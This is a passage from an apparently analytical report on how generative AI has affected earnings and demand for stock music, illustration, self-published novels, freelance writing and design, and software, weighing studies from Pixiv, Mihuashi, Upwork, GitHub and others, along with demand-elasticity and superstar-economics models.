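The study projected that AI music would take around 60 per cent of music libraries' revenues by 2028. The underlying figure is 57 per cent, and it covers a much wider market that includes music for social media, brands, shops and public places as well as programmes. PMP Strategy expected AI music sold for these purposes to be worth €5 billion in 2028, which puts the whole segment at nearly €9 billion, many times MIDiA's estimate for production music. The 57 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what a library such as Epidemic Sound might lose.

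The next table compares the forecast losses with what happened to collections in 2025, as reported by Schlinger (2026) in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*.

| Source of music royalties | Forecast loss by 2028, compared with no AI | Change in collections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, mostly streaming | 30% | +27.9% |
| Live and background music | 22% | +7.7% |
| Television and radio | 22% | About −3% |

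About 52 per cent of the year's growth in collections came from a new member, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which CISAC counted for the first time. The Collective collects streaming royalties in the United States. Without it, total collections would have risen by about 5.4 per cent instead of 11.3, and digital collections by roughly 12 per cent. Total collections grew by more than 7 per cent in 2023 and more than 6 per cent in 2024, so growth may be slowing, but the change is too small to show why.

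Television and radio royalties had barely grown since 2015, and had fallen by 5.3 per cent in 2023 before rising by 1.2 per cent in 2024. The fall that followed looks like the predicted damage, but it may have other causes.

AI's effect on television royalties may also arrive late. In the earlier PRS for Music example, each point was worth £5.26. If generated tracks replaced a fifth of that music and the society paid nothing for them, the same money would be divided among fewer points, worth £6.58 each. Composers whose tracks were replaced would earn less and the others more, but the total would fall only once the broadcaster negotiated a smaller fee.

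Streaming offers a more direct test. PMP Strategy expected AI music to replace human music worth about 5 per cent of streaming revenue by 2025 and 18 per cent by 2028. On Deezer, AI music accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, below the 2025 figure, and most of those streams earned nothing. Deezer does not recommend AI tracks, so the forecast could be more accurate for other services. On the available evidence, AI uploads have grown as fast as anyone feared, but they have diverted less in royalties than feared.

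### Worry and lost commissions

More than 2,630 PRS for Music members responded to a survey about AI that the organisation published in January 2026. Harteam Moore (2026), in *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*, reported that 79 per cent were worried about competition from AI music, up five percentage points from August 2023, and 76 per cent agreed that AI could harm creators' livelihoods.

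Members' worry about AI doesn't show that they have lost income, since a songwriter who has lost nothing can reasonably worry about the next ten years. PRS for Music's members also include pop songwriters, so the survey doesn't describe library composers alone. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply. The rise in worry since 2023 was small considering how much the generators improved over that period.

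There is much less direct evidence of lost commissions for composers than for photographers. The British photographers' association asked its members how many jobs they had lost to AI, but nobody appears to have asked library composers. By mid-2024 the heads of two libraries that had licensed music to AI developers, Rightsify and Audiosparx, were telling Billboard that their other business had not suffered. They had an interest in saying so, and music generators have improved a great deal since.

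Phipps's own career helps show why the losses would be hard to count. He left a full-time job writing for a library after looking into the future of AI music, tried working for an AI start-up, and then went back to writing for libraries. AI had changed where he worked without any client cancelling a commission. He expected generators to "cut off the bottom rungs of the ladder" for young composers, who pay their rent with library music while they look for film work. Composers who never get a first brief would not show up in a count of lost jobs.

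If a track on a marketplace sells twice a year instead of four times, its composer can't tell whether the missing buyers used a generator, took out a subscription or found one of the thousands of new tracks by other people.

### Why libraries sell music to AI developers

Developers need hundreds of thousands of recordings to train a competitive music generator. Production libraries have them, with descriptions attached, and usually control all the rights. Like the picture libraries, they have begun to license their catalogues for training, although the resulting generators may compete with them.

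Rightsify's founder, Alex Bestall, licensed the company's existing catalogue to several AI developers and agreed to deliver more music over the next two or three years. To meet those orders, the company employed 24 full-time musicians and almost 100 contractors. Rightsify buys its tracks outright, so it receives the training fees, and musicians benefit mainly through new work. Audiosparx, which does not own its tracks, asked its musicians before licensing the tracks to Stability AI, the maker of Stable Audio. About 90 per cent agreed.

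Most of these contracts are secret, but SourceAudio has published enough for a rough estimate of the money involved. Rights holders had put 14 million tracks into its training programme by 2025, and the buyers included ElevenLabs, best known for its AI voices. Rights holders receive the money up front or over the life of each licence, according to Eggersten, in *SourceAudio launched the first comprehensive AI dataset licensing marketplace*. The programme was bringing in more than $1.35 million a year at that stage and later more than $10 million (Eggersten, in *SourceAudio Signs Dataset Licensing Deal with Music AI*).

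Spread evenly over 14 million tracks, $10 million a year is about 71 cents per track. The composer would usually share that with a publisher or library. Each licence probably covers only some of the tracks, so many may earn nothing.

SourceAudio says advertising agencies pay $2,000 to use a track, far more than the 71 cents per song from training, but few tracks ever get such a placement. The platform handled about 100,000 placements in 2024 and hosted 34 million songs the following year, or roughly one placement for every 340 songs. At $2,000 each, placements would earn the average song about $5.90 a year, and most placements probably cost less. If placements averaged $243, they would bring in as much as training.

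On those figures, the licence is worth taking if the average track loses fewer than one in eight placements as a result. A composer whose music never sells has almost nothing to lose, while one whose tracks regularly appear in commercials risks much more for the same 71 cents.

The decision is also harder for a group than for one person. A composer who keeps 100 tracks out of a pool of 14 million gives up about $71 a year, but the developer still has nearly as much training data and the generator gets built anyway. "Someone will always take the deal," Phipps told Billboard, though he thought the deals were "short-term money for a long-term loss". Some developers also believe they can train on music without paying, which weakens a library's threat to refuse. Bestall expected AI to threaten his existing business and built his own generator, Hydra II, to make background music for cafés and hotel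 lobbies.

The Production Music Association opposes this reasoning in *AI Training Licenses*. It points out that a film producer uses a licensed track in one film, while a developer gains a permanent ability to make similar music. It advises libraries that do sign to demand a share of the generator's later revenue and a ban on output that competes with production music. A developer selling background music could hardly accept that ban, so the association is almost advising libraries not to sign.

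Ed Newton-Rex, who once ran the audio team at Stability AI and now certifies developers that license their training data, suggested less drastic terms in Billboard. Since nobody can remove one library's music from a finished model, he would require the developer to retire or retrain the model when the licence ends. He also warned against licensing to open-source developers, because they cannot recall a model that the public has downloaded.

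The Swedish rights society Stim is piloting a collective alternative. Its members can let developers train on their music under a common licence, and a start-up called Sureel estimates how much each training track influenced the generator's output, as *Sweden’s STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* explains. The first licensee is a small generator called Songfox. Composers who left Stim to write for Epidemic Sound cannot take part.

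## Illustration, books, freelance work and software

AI may not affect illustrators, freelance writers and software developers the way it affected contributors to picture and music libraries. Researchers have studied all three groups since 2022, mostly with data from websites that record what people post, request or sell. Most of the studies compare how much two groups changed after an AI generator appeared, as Goldberg and Lam did for stock images.

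### Drawings posted online

Pixiv is a Japanese website where people post drawings in the style of anime and manga, which anyone can view for free. Artists use the site to win followers, and some earn money from subscriptions, commissions or printed books. On 3 October 2022 the company behind NovelAI released an image generator made for this style, for as little as $10 a month. In November, AI-generated work made up about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 per cent of new comics.

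The generator was bad at comics because its output was partly random, so the same prompt produced a different drawing each time. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) shows two pictures from one prompt in which the guitar and the clothes don't match. This doesn't matter in a single illustration, but in a comic, a character whose jacket changes between panels looks like a mistake, and an artist who had to redraw every panel would save little time. Generators have since become much better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists may no longer have this protection.

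Kim and colleagues followed about 735,000 people who had posted on Pixiv before the launch, using the comic artists as their comparison group. In the six months after the launch, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to comic artists'. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the people followed had switched to AI. Most AI-generated pictures came from newcomers, who posted about 15 a month each, while established illustrators averaged 1.6.

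Viewers also paid less attention to each drawing. Bookmarks, which save a picture for later, fell by 28 to 32 per cent per illustration relative to comics. Some of that fall would be expected because generated pictures also received bookmarks. They would have received about 22 per cent of them if viewers had saved as many new pictures as before and treated generated ones like any others.

The loss was largest for the franchises that attracted the most AI pictures. In a franchise where newcomers posted one generated picture for every two drawings that artists used to post, bookmarks per drawing ended up about 45 per cent lower, on the study's estimates, than in a franchise with no AI pictures. Uploads were only about 7 per cent lower, and that difference could be due to chance.

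Commercial illustrators, who mainly posted links to paid work, cut back their uploads less than other illustrators when both are measured against a single baseline. Kim and colleagues report a larger fall for them, 14.3 per cent against 9.4 per cent, because they compared each group with comic artists of the same kind, and commercial comic artists had started posting about 12 per cent more than other comic artists. How much people posted mattered more. The most prolific 1 per cent of illustrators reduced their uploads by about 15 per cent, while the least active half posted 7 per cent more, possibly because AI helped beginners with sketches.

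The study can't show how many illustrators quit. Kim and colleagues followed each person only until their last post, so someone who quit in October drops out of the data instead of being counted as posting nothing in later months. If illustrators quit more often than comic artists, the true fall was larger than 10.1 per cent. The study has no income figures either.

The 21 per cent fall that Lin found on DeviantArt probably has a different cause. DeviantArt launched its own generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022 and by default included every member's work in the training data. It reversed the default two days later, but by then many artists had closed their accounts or stopped posting in protest. Lin compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 people who made jewellery, dolls and other crafts, none of whom used AI. Digital artists who also had professional Instagram accounts posted 24 per cent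 less on DeviantArt but no less on Instagram, so they were still making pictures.

The 21 per cent estimate is also uncertain. An ordinary linear regression on the same data gives 12 per cent, which is too imprecise to rule out no change. Every artist in the sample had once appeared on DeviantArt's daily page of featured work, and Kim and colleagues argue that studies of such successful artists exaggerate the average effect. Lin also found that about 11 per cent of artists had begun using AI, and that the established artists among them posted 55 to 60 per cent more than before.

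### Drawings made to order

The same NovelAI generator seems to have had the opposite effect on Mihuashi, a Chinese website where clients hire artists. On 6 October 2022 hackers stole the model and published it, so anyone could run it for free. Until then, few people in China had been able to use an image generator. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) examined 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023, comparing those for *tachie* (full-length character drawings) with those for wallpapers, which they thought the generator couldn't do well.

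Their summary gives a 64 per cent fall in average price, a 121 per cent rise in orders and a 56 per cent rise in revenue. These figures are changes in logarithms, as in Goldberg and Lam's paper, and convert to a 47 per cent fall in price, a 235 per cent rise in orders and a 76 per cent rise in revenue. They also count every order that a client posted, though only about a third ended in a finished drawing. For completed orders, the price fell by 39 per cent, their number rose by 223 per cent and revenue rose by 97 per cent.

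Suppose an artist completed ten drawings a month at 900 yuan each before the leak and kept the same share of the market afterwards. They would then complete about 32 a month at 550 yuan each and earn nearly twice as much, but drawing them all by hand would take more than three times the work. Zhang and colleagues did not record how long a drawing took or whether the artist used AI, so it is unclear whether artists earned more per hour.

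Artists who had registered before the leak, not newcomers with generators, won 97 per cent of later orders. Most of the growth came from people who wanted cheap drawings for private use. These orders multiplied about 19 times, while their average price fell by 63 per cent. Orders with a commercial licence rose by 48 per cent, and their price fell by only about 9 per cent.

This is the most encouraging result for artists in any of the studies, but the evidence for it is weak. The comparison has only one category on each side, so anything else that happened to *tachie* or wallpapers that winter would look like an effect of AI. The paper reports almost no statistical uncertainty, a sign that its method can't work with so few groups. A nineteenfold jump in a few months could also come from a promotion or a change in how the site labelled orders. The prices are the bottom of each client's budget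 range, which may differ from what the client paid.

Even so, the Chinese result and the fall on Pixiv can both be true. Someone browsing Pixiv can look at a generated picture instead of a drawn one. A client on Mihuashi wants a particular character and usually asks for changes, so a client who generates a picture may still need an artist to correct it. The Mihuashi figures include any artists who used AI to work faster, whereas Lin left them out, and very few of the artists on Pixiv had switched. The number of posts is also a poor measure of income, because an illustrator with plenty of commissions may have less time to post.

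### Self-published novels

A self-published novel on Amazon is much more like a stock picture. Its author writes it before anyone has agreed to buy it, listing it costs almost nothing, and readers find it through the same searches and rankings as every other title. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy through an AI detector and matched each novel to its daily sales.

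A novel counted as substantially AI when the detector flagged more than a quarter of its text. Such novels made up 20 per cent of the sample and earned 11 per cent of the revenue in their first three months or so on sale. Novels with no detected AI text made up 63 per cent of the sample and earned 73 per cent of the revenue. AI novels therefore sold poorly on average, but there were so many that by spring 2026 they accounted for about a fifth of all sales in the sample.

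Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that this volume takes sales and rankings from human authors even if the AI books are no better. Their main comparison is that the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Much of that gap would have appeared without AI, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. The first quarter has three months of releases and the last has more than three years. A steady flow of new books would have made the catalogue 13 times as large. It became 38 times as large, so releases did speed up, but older novels sell fewer copies, so average revenue per novel would have fallen anyway.

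A better test compares books over the same period, from advance orders through the first 90 days on sale. On that measure, novels with no AI text earned less per title if they were released in 2025 than in 2023, in seven of the eight genres. The comparison leaves out AI books, so weak ones can't have pulled down the average. Human-written books also held about 63 per cent of the top 25 places in the genres and months where AI was most common, compared with about 88 per cent where it was least common. These rankings cover only books in the sample.

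The one exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where revenue per human-written novel rose by 35 per cent. AI reached this genre last, so Chakrabarty and colleagues take the exception as evidence that AI caused the losses elsewhere. But a fashion for fantasy could have had the same effect. Revenue per title also rose across the market in 2024, when AI novels were already spreading. And if some of the better-selling authors began using AI, their departure from the "no AI" group would have lowered its average even if they kept all their readers. The evidence shows only associations, which is how Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons.

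The sales data came from one of the five largest publishers. Publishers have an interest in the copyright lawsuits over AI training, where a judge has suggested that evidence of a flooded market could decide whether the training was legal.

The average copy of a book cost about a fifth more in early 2026 than three years earlier, because revenue grew faster than the number of copies sold, whereas stock photograph prices fell. Revenue became spread over more titles, with a few large winners. Eight novels with substantial AI text, published under one author name, earned $1.7 million before Amazon's commission. An author known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romances under 21 names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 of each.

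### Freelance writing, translation and design

On freelance platforms such as Upwork, a client posts a job, freelancers apply and the client picks one. Each post leaves a record, so researchers could look for an effect within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, compared job posts for writing and coding with posts for work that needs more manual skill. Within eight months, writing and coding posts had fallen by 21 per cent relative to the others. The Decoder reported that, among the same 1.4 million posts, those for writing fell by 30 per cent, software by 21 per cent, and graphic design and 3D modelling by 17 per cent.

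Translators had lost work to Google's machine translation before ChatGPT. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) estimated that after ChatGPT's release, demand for writing and translation fell to between 20 and 50 per cent below its previous trend, and that jobs lasting one to three weeks fell most. Demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24 per cent and demand for chatbot developers nearly tripled, but few translators could have moved into that work quickly.

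The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which the number of active freelance writers and translators fell after ChatGPT's release. The number of jobs fell faster than the number of people looking for them, so the freelancers who stayed faced more competition.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) provides the best evidence on income, using the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers. In the five months after ChatGPT appeared, writers and editors got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less than freelancers in fields less exposed to AI. Designers and image editors had almost the same losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. Income fell more than the number of jobs, which suggests that the average job paid about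 3 per cent less.

These losses are much smaller than the fall in job posts, partly because Hui and colleagues collected profiles in April 2023 and so missed anyone who had already closed their account. They also couldn't see work outside Upwork. The average freelancer in the sample made around $200 a month there, which puts the typical loss at about $10.

Experience and good reviews did not protect freelancers. Hui and colleagues found "suggestive evidence" that the best freelancers lost more than others. *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, presents the finding more firmly, quoting Hui as saying that they "are losing out more than anyone else". Teutloff and colleagues found that clients also wanted fewer novices, even in fields that AI had helped. An established writer may therefore have lost regular income while a beginner found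 it harder to get a first job.

Newer figures suggest that freelance writing kept shrinking. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* that posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of all Upwork posts between the first halves of 2023 and 2025. Over the following year, content writing's share of posts fell again, from about 1.8 to 1.3 per cent, and the share for art and illustration fell from about 1.2 to 1.1 per cent. Video and animation grew from 8.6 to 10 per cent, so clients were still hiring people for work that AI could only partly finish.

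Chin and colleagues also compared 63 kinds of work with what people ask ChatGPT to do. In 43 of them, freelance work lost ground where ChatGPT use was relatively high or gained ground where it was low. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern, so ChatGPT use alone is a poor predictor. OpenAI and Upwork employees wrote the report, and both companies benefit from the idea that AI moves freelance work around instead of destroying it. Its figures cover what clients offered, not what freelancers earned.

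Companies' spending records point to a steeper fall. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, which manages business expenses. Among companies that had bought from freelance platforms in early 2022, the platforms' share of spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the companies that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025.

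Stevens chose companies because they were buying freelance work in 2022. A firm that needed a website then might not need another three years later, with or without AI. The companies that had relied most on freelancers added only three cents of AI spending for every dollar they cut from freelance spending. Stevens reads this as a huge saving, but it would also fit companies that had finished their projects. Their freelance spending was already falling before ChatGPT appeared.

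Freelancers often see AI as both a help and a threat. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), researchers interviewed 30 Bangladeshis who worked through online platforms. Ten of the 11 in design and media used AI, and seven of the 11 said it was replacing work. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in "at most 15 minutes". Thirty interviews can't measure lost income, but they show why a designer might keep using a tool that lowers the value of the job.

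### Programmers and app stores

Programmers have some protection that stock photographers lack, because writing code is only one stage of making software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

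Each generation of tools raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, further. Programs that complete a line as the developer types raised it by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent, and finished releases by 30 per cent. A developer who used to make 100 commits and ten releases a year would now make 280 commits and 13 releases.

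Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still had to do. Someone has to check the new code, fit it into the rest of the program and decide when it is ready. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, so unlimited code would still produce only a limited number of releases. The later agents took over some of the checking and assembling, and the gap may narrow as they improve.

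The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Downloads of new Android apps were flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell.

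Something similar happened at Shutterstock, where the library grew faster than customers' demand for pictures. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were worse or people never found them. Three months is also a short time for an app to attract users, and the store data leave out software that companies build for themselves.

The study may exaggerate a new tool's effect if developers adopt it just as they start a busy project, although similar tests on coding tools without AI were meant to catch this. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a much smaller gain. It found that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024, before agents became common, and that only experienced programmers benefited. Neither study measured programmers' pay or how many of them lost their jobs, so hiring could have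 risen, fallen or stayed the same as programmers produced more code but few extra releases.

### Changes by field

The table compares the main estimates. For freelance work, volume means the number of jobs clients posted. A blank cell means the studies have no usable measure.

| Field | Study | Volume | Price | Human earnings | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrations on Pixiv | Kim and colleagues | Illustrators' uploads −10%; AI share of new illustrations 22% | | | |
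| Digital art on DeviantArt | Lin | Uploads −21%, no clear fall on Instagram | | | No clear change, but closed accounts are missing |
| Character drawings on Mihuashi | Zhang and colleagues | Completed orders +223% | −39% | Total +97%; per artist unknown | |
| Self-published novels | Chakrabarty and colleagues | Releases grew faster than sales | About +20% a copy | Launch revenue per human-written title down in 7 of 8 genres | |
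| Freelance writing | Demirci and colleagues; Hui and colleagues | −30% | About −3% a job | −5% | Fewer active freelancers |
| Freelance translation | Teutloff and colleagues; *AI and jobs* | −20% to −50%, with writing | | Down, no figure | Fewer active freelancers |
| Freelance design | Demirci and colleagues; Hui and colleagues | −17% | About −3% a job | −5% | |
| Software | Demirer and colleagues | Commits +180%, releases +30%, use of new apps flat or falling | | | |

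## What the cases predict for other work

Cheaper supply lowered most people's earnings in these markets, but its effects on prices, sales and the number of people working varied. In the table, typical earnings are those of an ordinary supplier who did not use AI.

| Case | Price | Volume sold | Typical earnings | Headcount | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microstock photographs | Fell steeply | Multiplied | Fell for people living on stock | More contributors, fewer full-time livings | High, but unmeasured |
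| Music subscriptions | Fell steeply | Probably rose | Fell, by composers' own accounts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Spotify's background music | Lower royalties | Rose for commissioned tracks | Fell for musicians who lost playlist places | Unknown | Very high |
| AI images in one stock library | Unchanged | Rose | Probably fell after costs | Over a quarter fewer non-AI artists | Rose among non-AI sellers |
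| Shutterstock since 2025 | Steady per download | Fell by about a fifth | Fell | Unknown | Unknown |
| Freelance writing | Fell slightly | Fell | Fell | Fell | Unknown |
| Self-published novels | Rose | Rose | Fell in most genres | Unknown | More even, with a few big winners |
| Software | Unknown | More apps, little extra use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A falling price is a poor warning sign. The library that accepted AI images never cut its price, and Shutterstock earned as much per download in late 2026 as it had a year earlier. Sales volume distinguishes the cases better. Sales rose where the cheap supply was sold alongside the existing work, and fell where customers could make the product themselves.

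### When cheaper work creates jobs

Whether cheaper work means fewer workers depends largely on how much more of it people buy. The economist James Bessen used this to explain why American textile, steel and car makers added jobs for decades while machines reduced the labour needed for each product, then began to cut them. Cloth was expensive at first, so people bought far more of it as the price fell. Once they owned plenty of clothes, further price cuts increased sales only a little.

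Suppose each worker produces A times as much as before for the same wage, and competition brings the price down in step, to 1/A of the old one. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is the same at every price, people buy A^e times as much. Each unit needs only 1/A as much labour, so employment changes by this factor:

A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

| Elasticity | Quantity bought after a tenfold gain | Employment after a tenfold gain | Employment after a 30 per cent gain |
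|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | −68% | −12% |
| 1 | 10 times | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 32 times | +216% | +14% |

Total spending changes by the same factor as employment, so revenue gives a rough estimate of the elasticity, e. If prices fall sharply and revenue stays level, e is about 1, provided nothing else changed demand.

A tenfold gain is far more than most researchers have measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the usual gain at 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 per cent in most workplace experiments. AI agents have improved quickly since many of those experiments, so larger gains are plausible, but the last column is closer to the gains measured so far.

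The formula also assumes people do all the extra work. If AI does some of the work alone and people keep a share s, employment is multiplied by s × A^(e − 1). At an elasticity of 1.5, a tenfold gain would leave slightly more jobs than before even if people kept only a third of the work. After a 30 per cent gain, losing an eighth of the work to AI would cancel out the extra demand.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulation of firms that can hire AI workers as well as people. AI ended up doing about a third of the work whether demand was elastic or not. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, where reduced hiring eliminated more jobs than layoffs did, but by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4. According to the formula, if people keep two thirds of the work, productivity has to rise 2.25-fold at an elasticity of 1.5 before employment recovers,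 but only by about 14 per cent at an elasticity of 4. Demand that is only slightly elastic may therefore fail to save jobs.

How much of the work people keep depends on how easily AI can replace human skill. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) has an example in which technology and human skill together produce 10 units of output. An improvement in the technology raises output to 14.8 if technology substitutes easily for skill, and to 13.3 if it substitutes poorly. If the technology were ten times as good, output would be about 50 with easy substitution and 18 with poor substitution. With poor substitution, output could never pass 20 unless people contributed more, so a firm facing that limit has to hire people to grow.

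### What the cases suggest about demand

iStockphoto's price rise in January 2008 is the closest thing to a direct test. Revenue per download rose by 28 per cent in a quarter, while downloads grew by 2 per cent instead of the usual 8 to 21. If downloads would otherwise have grown at their usual rate, the price elasticity of demand, e, was between 0.2 and 0.7. But customers had only a few months to look elsewhere, and many later did.

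Over the longer period, total revenue from stock pictures stayed roughly level as prices collapsed, which suggests an elasticity of about 1. The true value was probably lower, since the spread of websites would have increased demand for pictures anyway. The formula also assumes that each worker's pay stays the same, but in microstock far more contributors shared a similar amount of money, so level revenue didn't protect the people who had been living on it.

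Drawings on Mihuashi, the Chinese commission site, suggest a price elasticity of demand of about 2.4. For orders with a commercial licence, the figure is above 4. That is an implausibly strong response to a 9 per cent price cut, so something else probably also raised orders.

The elasticity of demand for freelance writing can't be estimated, because the price and the number of jobs fell together. Clients may well be using more text than before, but they need fewer people to write it.

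None of these studies measured the price of software. The flat use of new apps suggests weak consumer demand, but companies may want much more software for their own use.

For OpenAI, Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, asked the company's own models to estimate how much more people would buy if the output of each of 921 occupations became 10 per cent cheaper. The estimates were 0.8 for home health aides, 0.3 to 0.45 for teachers, and among the highest for graphic designers and software developers. Richmond acknowledges that these are rough approximations. The estimate for designers could be right and still mislead about jobs, because people can get more design without hiring a designer, as when a café owner generates six logos instead of commissioning one. Freelance design posts fell by 17 per cent after image generators came out.

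### What protects a higher price

A newspaper can't use a generated picture of last night's winning goal. Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, gives a more general reason why some human creators should survive. If AI met every need for content, nobody could earn a living making anything new, and the models would have only old material to learn from. Li borrowed the argument from finance, where nobody would pay to research a company if its share price already reflected everything there was to know.

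Li also assumed that models can only rework what they learned in training, which looks dated now that they can search for recent information. But somebody still has to be at the match with a camera. That need should continue to protect photographers as models improve, because better fakes give a newspaper more reason to pay a source it trusts. It protects few of them, though, because one agency photographer can supply hundreds of newspapers. It also depends on those newspapers having the money to pay.

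Exclusivity has become a weaker selling point. Getty stopped selling rights-managed licences for creative pictures in 2020, before image generators were good enough to compete, and a generator can now give every customer a picture nobody else has. But the customer often can't own the copyright in that picture, so a company still needs human work in a logo or jingle that it wants to stop competitors from copying. That work may now take a designer an hour instead of a week.

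Legal clearance protects whoever can credibly promise it. Photo libraries have made that promise for years, but the advantage is passing to AI companies. Adobe now offers Firefly as safe for commercial use, and some music developers train only on licensed recordings. Clearance did little to protect photographers anyway. At the library that Goldberg and Lam studied, pictures that needed a signed release lost about as many sales as the others.

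Work made to a client's brief is protected as long as the client finds it easier to explain the job to a person than to a machine. For the comic artists on Pixiv, that protection may have lasted only a few years. A designer who remembers why the client rejected the last three logos has a longer-lasting advantage, though a company could give an AI system the same history.

A good reputation seems to matter less than it did. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and nearly 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 per cent. Freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings together became about 7.8 per cent worse at predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better predictor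 because clients were shopping more on price.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), by contrast, found that employers on the platform Freelancer trusted cover letters less once AI made polished ones easy to write, and gave more weight to past work on the site. Both results could hold if employers now give a track record more weight than a letter, but give the two together less weight than price. Either way, beginners without a track record are worse off.

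Some buyers might still pay extra for work made by a person, but they would need proof. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) cites a test by Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos in which 97 per cent of listeners couldn't tell AI music from human music. Other buyers, such as someone choosing music for a café, probably don't care who made it.

### Where the money goes

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how a small difference in talent can produce a huge difference in income. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, this requires that listeners regard several mediocre singers as a poor substitute for one great one, and that technology let one singer serve the whole market, as records did.

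Suppose a million people would each pay up to $10 for one singer's recording and $9 for another's, and copies cost nothing to make. If the singers compete on price, the stronger one can charge just under $1 and win every customer, even if the weaker one charges nothing. The stronger singer earns nearly $1 million and the weaker one nothing, although listeners think one is only a little better and both could have filled a local hall before recorded music.

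Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, disagreed with Rosen about how far talent explains success. In his theory, stars can emerge among equally talented artists because people get more out of music they already know and can discuss with friends, so an artist who gets ahead early, even by luck, tends to stay ahead.

Neither explanation fits Johan Röhr, the Swedish composer with 656 artist names on Spotify. His listeners didn't know who he was, so they can't have been following a star, and thousands of other quiet piano pieces would have suited them equally well. His recordings could reach everyone at no extra cost, as in Rosen's model, but he got his audience through places on Spotify's playlists.

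Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2019), in *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius*, extended the idea of scarce talent to the whole economy. Digital technology makes ordinary labour and capital abundant, so the gains go to whatever remains scarce and necessary, which they called genius. Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques (2021), in *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks*, broadened the idea from genius to any "bottleneck" that technology can't duplicate. They estimated that the proportion of American workers in the superstar part of the economy stayed at about 3 per cent from 1980 to 2016, but that this group's share of national income almost doubled.

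Their bottlenecks also include what they call virtual real estate, such as copyrights and networks that customers have already settled on. That describes these markets better than scarce genius does. Spotify could save money on background music without finding a better composer because it controlled the playlists. Epidemic Sound bought tracks outright and kept whatever the tracks earned from subscribers.

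Control over access to content can lose its value, though. Getty and Shutterstock owned or controlled access to hundreds of millions of pictures, but this was valuable only while good pictures were hard to get. Shutterstock's content sales are now shrinking, and Getty's bankruptcy plan would wipe out its shareholders, although debt was the main cause of the bankruptcy. Adobe is better placed because it can sell Firefly to the designers who used to buy stock images.

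Income is therefore likely to concentrate in other fields where one product can serve everybody and most people accept the first thing a platform offers them. Income from work done for one client at a time can't concentrate among workers in that way, but it can concentrate among companies if a few AI developers replace thousands of small suppliers.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models that shift in the United States up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In its modest scenario, unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. The scenarios show the effects of different rates of AI progress but don't establish which rate is likely.

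### Objections to the comparison

Microstock added human suppliers, so when a designer bought a one-dollar picture in 2006, part of that dollar still went to a photographer. AI lets buyers skip the market, and a designer who uses an image generator pays no photographer.

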